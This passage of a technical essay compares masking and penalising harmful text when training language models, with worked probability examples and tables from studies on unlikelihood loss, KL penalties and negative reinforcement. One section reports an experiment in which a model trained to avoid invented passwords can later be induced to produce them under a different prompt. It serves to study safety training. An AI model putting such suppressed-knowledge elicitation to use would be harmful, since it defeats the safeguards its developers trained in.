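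The penalty may have an advantage when someone is trying to provoke the model. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compared five training objectives that use scores of how desirable each piece of text is. Conditional training, which labels text as good or bad with special tokens, was the best overall, but unlikelihood training did better when testers tried to elicit toxic output. Such a test can put the model partway through an insult, and a penalty gives it training on what to write next, while a sentence mask does not.

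### Where the removed probability goes

In the single step above, the probability of H fell by 0.24. B gained 0.21 of that and O only 0.03, so B went from three times as likely as O to four times. If B had been another insult, penalising H would have made that insult the most probable next word.

In a real network, generalization partly offsets this. Ren and Sutherland found that when training lowered the probability of a rejected answer, rephrasings of that answer also became less likely, although the model never trained on them. Penalising one insult may therefore lower the probability of its near-synonyms, but this effect may be smaller than the probability they gain from the insult's decline.

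Ren and Sutherland also identified a side effect of penalties, which they call the squeezing effect. It arises when training reverses the ordinary loss and minimises log p(x). The downward push on the token is then 1 − p(x), which is strongest when the token is improbable. Suppose a model gives three harmless words 60%, 30% and 9%, and an insult 1%. After one reversed step of size 1, the insult falls to 0.2% and the leading word rises to 68%, but the other two words fall to 25% and 6%. The insult lost less than one percentage point, so most of the leading word's gain came from the other harmless words.

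They observed this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. All the answers they tracked became less likely, including the preferred ones. The probability went to whichever token was already most likely at each point, and the summed log-probability of those tokens rose from −113 to −63. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's thesis, notes that machine unlearning and some reinforcement learning methods also use negative gradients. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes the same effect in models that handle images and text and attributes it to "easy negatives", rejected answers that already had a low probability under the model.

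How far this objection applies depends on the penalty. The table compares how strongly three penalties push down a token's logit. Zhu and colleagues analyse the last one in reinforcement learning, as discussed below.

| Penalty | Push | Token at 1% | Token at 60% | Token at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood loss | p | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Reversed ordinary loss | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
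| Negative reward | p(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

With the unlikelihood loss, the same step in the four-word example changes each word's probability by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. Squeezing is therefore a serious problem for the reversed loss but a minor one for the penalty in the Reddit experiment, whose weakness is with predictable words rather than unlikely ones.

The calculation for a single step may also be misleading about a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the Reddit experiment, checked at intervals whether the penalty was moving the model towards the answers it would eventually give. In an unlearning method that only penalises, the penalty did so throughout training. In DPO, it did so only late in training, and only on prompts from a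 different data set. In two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, it had no stable direction of its own and mostly worked against the rewards for good answers. Ordinary training combined with an unlikelihood loss also mixes upward and downward pressure on probabilities, so it is hard to predict from the penalty alone where a token's probability will end up.

### Passwords a model was trained to avoid

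A penalty can teach a model the text it is supposed to suppress. In *LLMs Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text* (2023), Fabien Roger used DPO to train Pythia-160M to avoid 2,560 invented passwords and prefer random ones when the prompt was the word "regular". He then trained it to write 95% of the forbidden passwords after the word "reverse". The other 5% appeared in training only as text to avoid, yet after "reverse" their likelihood rose to about 13% above chance, averaged over eight runs.

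No password would leak at that rate, since each was 16 tokens long with 26 options per token, or about 4 × 10²² possibilities. The effect also required freezing half of the network during part of the training, and the 13% was a temporary peak. Roger later added results for Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, and the effect held for only some of the models he tried.

The experiment matters mainly for its mechanism. To make particular passwords less likely than random ones, a model has to store something about them, and training in another context can put that knowledge to use. Roger also points out that anyone who can see the logits could look for strings whose logits are suspiciously low. Random passwords need no suppression, so masking them is the better choice. The unlikelihood loss should be less risky than DPO here, because its push on a token at chance level is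 only about 0.04.

### Holding a probability in place

If a developer is content with the starting model and only wants to keep it from getting worse, a KL penalty works better than a mask because the penalty resists changes caused by training on other text.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, apply a KL penalty to the unsafe parts of a response. They assume a company that fine-tunes its safe chat model on data from customers, some of it harmful. A guardrail model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, reads each response a few tokens at a time and estimates the probability s that it is safe so far. The loss is then

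L = Σₜ [sₜ ℓₜ + (1 − sₜ) λ KLₜ]

where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Safe passages get ordinary training, and unsafe ones get a pull back towards the original model. With λ at zero and every s rounded to 0 or 1, this would be a loss mask.

Peng and colleagues weight the KL penalty by the current model's probabilities p instead of the reference's q, so the gradient with respect to token x's logit is p(x)[log(p(x)/q(x)) − KL]. In the worked example, training on a missed H in a similar context raised the probability of H at the masked position from 0.60 to 0.79. If the reference is the starting model, a step of size 1 on this penalty lowers H's logit by 0.15. The same step on the unlikelihood loss would lower it by 0.79, and a mask would not change it. If H had stayed at 0.60, the KL penalty would have had no effect, but the unlikelihood loss would still have lowered H's logit.

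They first fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on entirely harmful data and tested it on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. The original model responded safely 90.2% of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 3.3%. The rate was 79.2% when they deleted the examples the guardrail flagged and 89.4% when they used the new loss. A model that had learned nothing would also have scored about 90%, so this test shows that the loss prevented harm but not that it let the model learn anything useful.

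A more demanding test mixed 5% harmful examples into maths problems:

| Fine-tuning method | Safe responses on AdvBench | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.2% | 33.0% |
| Deleting flagged examples | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| KL penalty on unsafe parts | 95.0% | 36.4% |

This beats deletion on both measures. Part of the gain may come from scoring responses piece by piece, which a mask could also do. Peng and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.25 to 2 but not zero, so they did not test how much the KL penalty adds to masking. Safe responses fell to 82.1% at λ = 2, so a stronger penalty was not always better.

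Their theoretical bound limits the fine-tuned model's harmfulness to that of the reference model, plus one term for how far the model has drifted from it and another for what the guardrail misses. Using a KL penalty to keep the model close to the reference therefore gives no protection if the reference model itself writes abuse freely.

Training can also deliberately keep harmful text as likely as before. Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (*A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, 2025) train a model to produce a warning token during harmful answers. After that token, a KL penalty keeps the rest of the answer close to what the original model would have written. The answer is no less harmful, but a filter can detect the warning token and block the answer.

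### Learning only from good answers

*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) directly compares ignoring bad text with penalising it in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempted 7,500 maths problems several times each, and a program checked the answers. The researchers trained one version of the model only on the correct answers, which amounts to masking the wrong ones, and another only by penalising the wrong answers.

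| Training on maths problems | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Correct answers rewarded | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers penalised | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both (PPO) | 76.6% | 96.3% |
| Both, with rewards at a tenth of their weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

The model that never trained on a correct answer did slightly better in a single attempt than the model trained only on correct answers. With 256 attempts, it solved as many problems as the starting model, while the model trained on correct answers solved nearly six percentage points fewer. Rewarding correct answers concentrates probability on the solutions the model happened to find, at the expense of other valid ones. On two sets of competition problems, however, training only on correct answers did slightly better in a single attempt (11.6% against 10.0%, and 62.6% against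 60.9%).

Zhu and colleagues argue that the penalty works because it shifts probability from a wrong step to alternatives that were already likely under the model, and in a model that is good at maths, many of these are right. The penalty also has little effect on tokens that are nearly certain, so it leaves the ordinary words in a wrong answer mostly unchanged.

Toxic comments from the web lack most of these advantages. Other people wrote them, whereas the model generated the wrong answers itself and so was likely to produce them. The comments' labels come from a fallible classifier, while a program could label the wrong answers reliably. And if training penalises an insult, the next most likely word may be another insult.

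Penalties can also cause problems in reinforcement learning. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) shows that penalising wrong answers in GRPO can leave correct answers barely more likely than before, or less likely. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same problem in agents that use search tools, where it is worst when the wrong responses are already improbable or closely resemble correct ones.

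That resemblance also makes wrong answers informative. According to *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025), an additional wrong example can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one during a critical phase of training. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites that paper's finding that near misses are much more useful than random errors, and trains a separate model to write plausible wrong answers. For harmful text, a near miss might be an insulting criticism that closely resembles a blunt but legitimate one. Penalising the insult could teach the model the difference or make it reluctant to criticise at all.

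Much of a bad answer may also be worth learning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on solutions with wrong final answers scored 31.67 percentage points higher on a maths competition than the standard instruction-tuned version, though it did 5 to 10 points worse across benchmarks than a model fine-tuned on correct solutions. Penalising every token in those wrong solutions would have made their sound steps less likely too, whereas with masking the model would only have missed the chance to learn them.

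A developer can use both methods on harmful text. Masking suits comments that other people wrote, where labels are uncertain and many of the words are harmless. A penalty could be reserved for abuse that the model itself generates in testing, much as Welleck and colleagues penalised repetition in their model's own continuations. The penalty would then apply to text the model is likely to produce. Wang and colleagues did not try this combination in their Reddit experiment.
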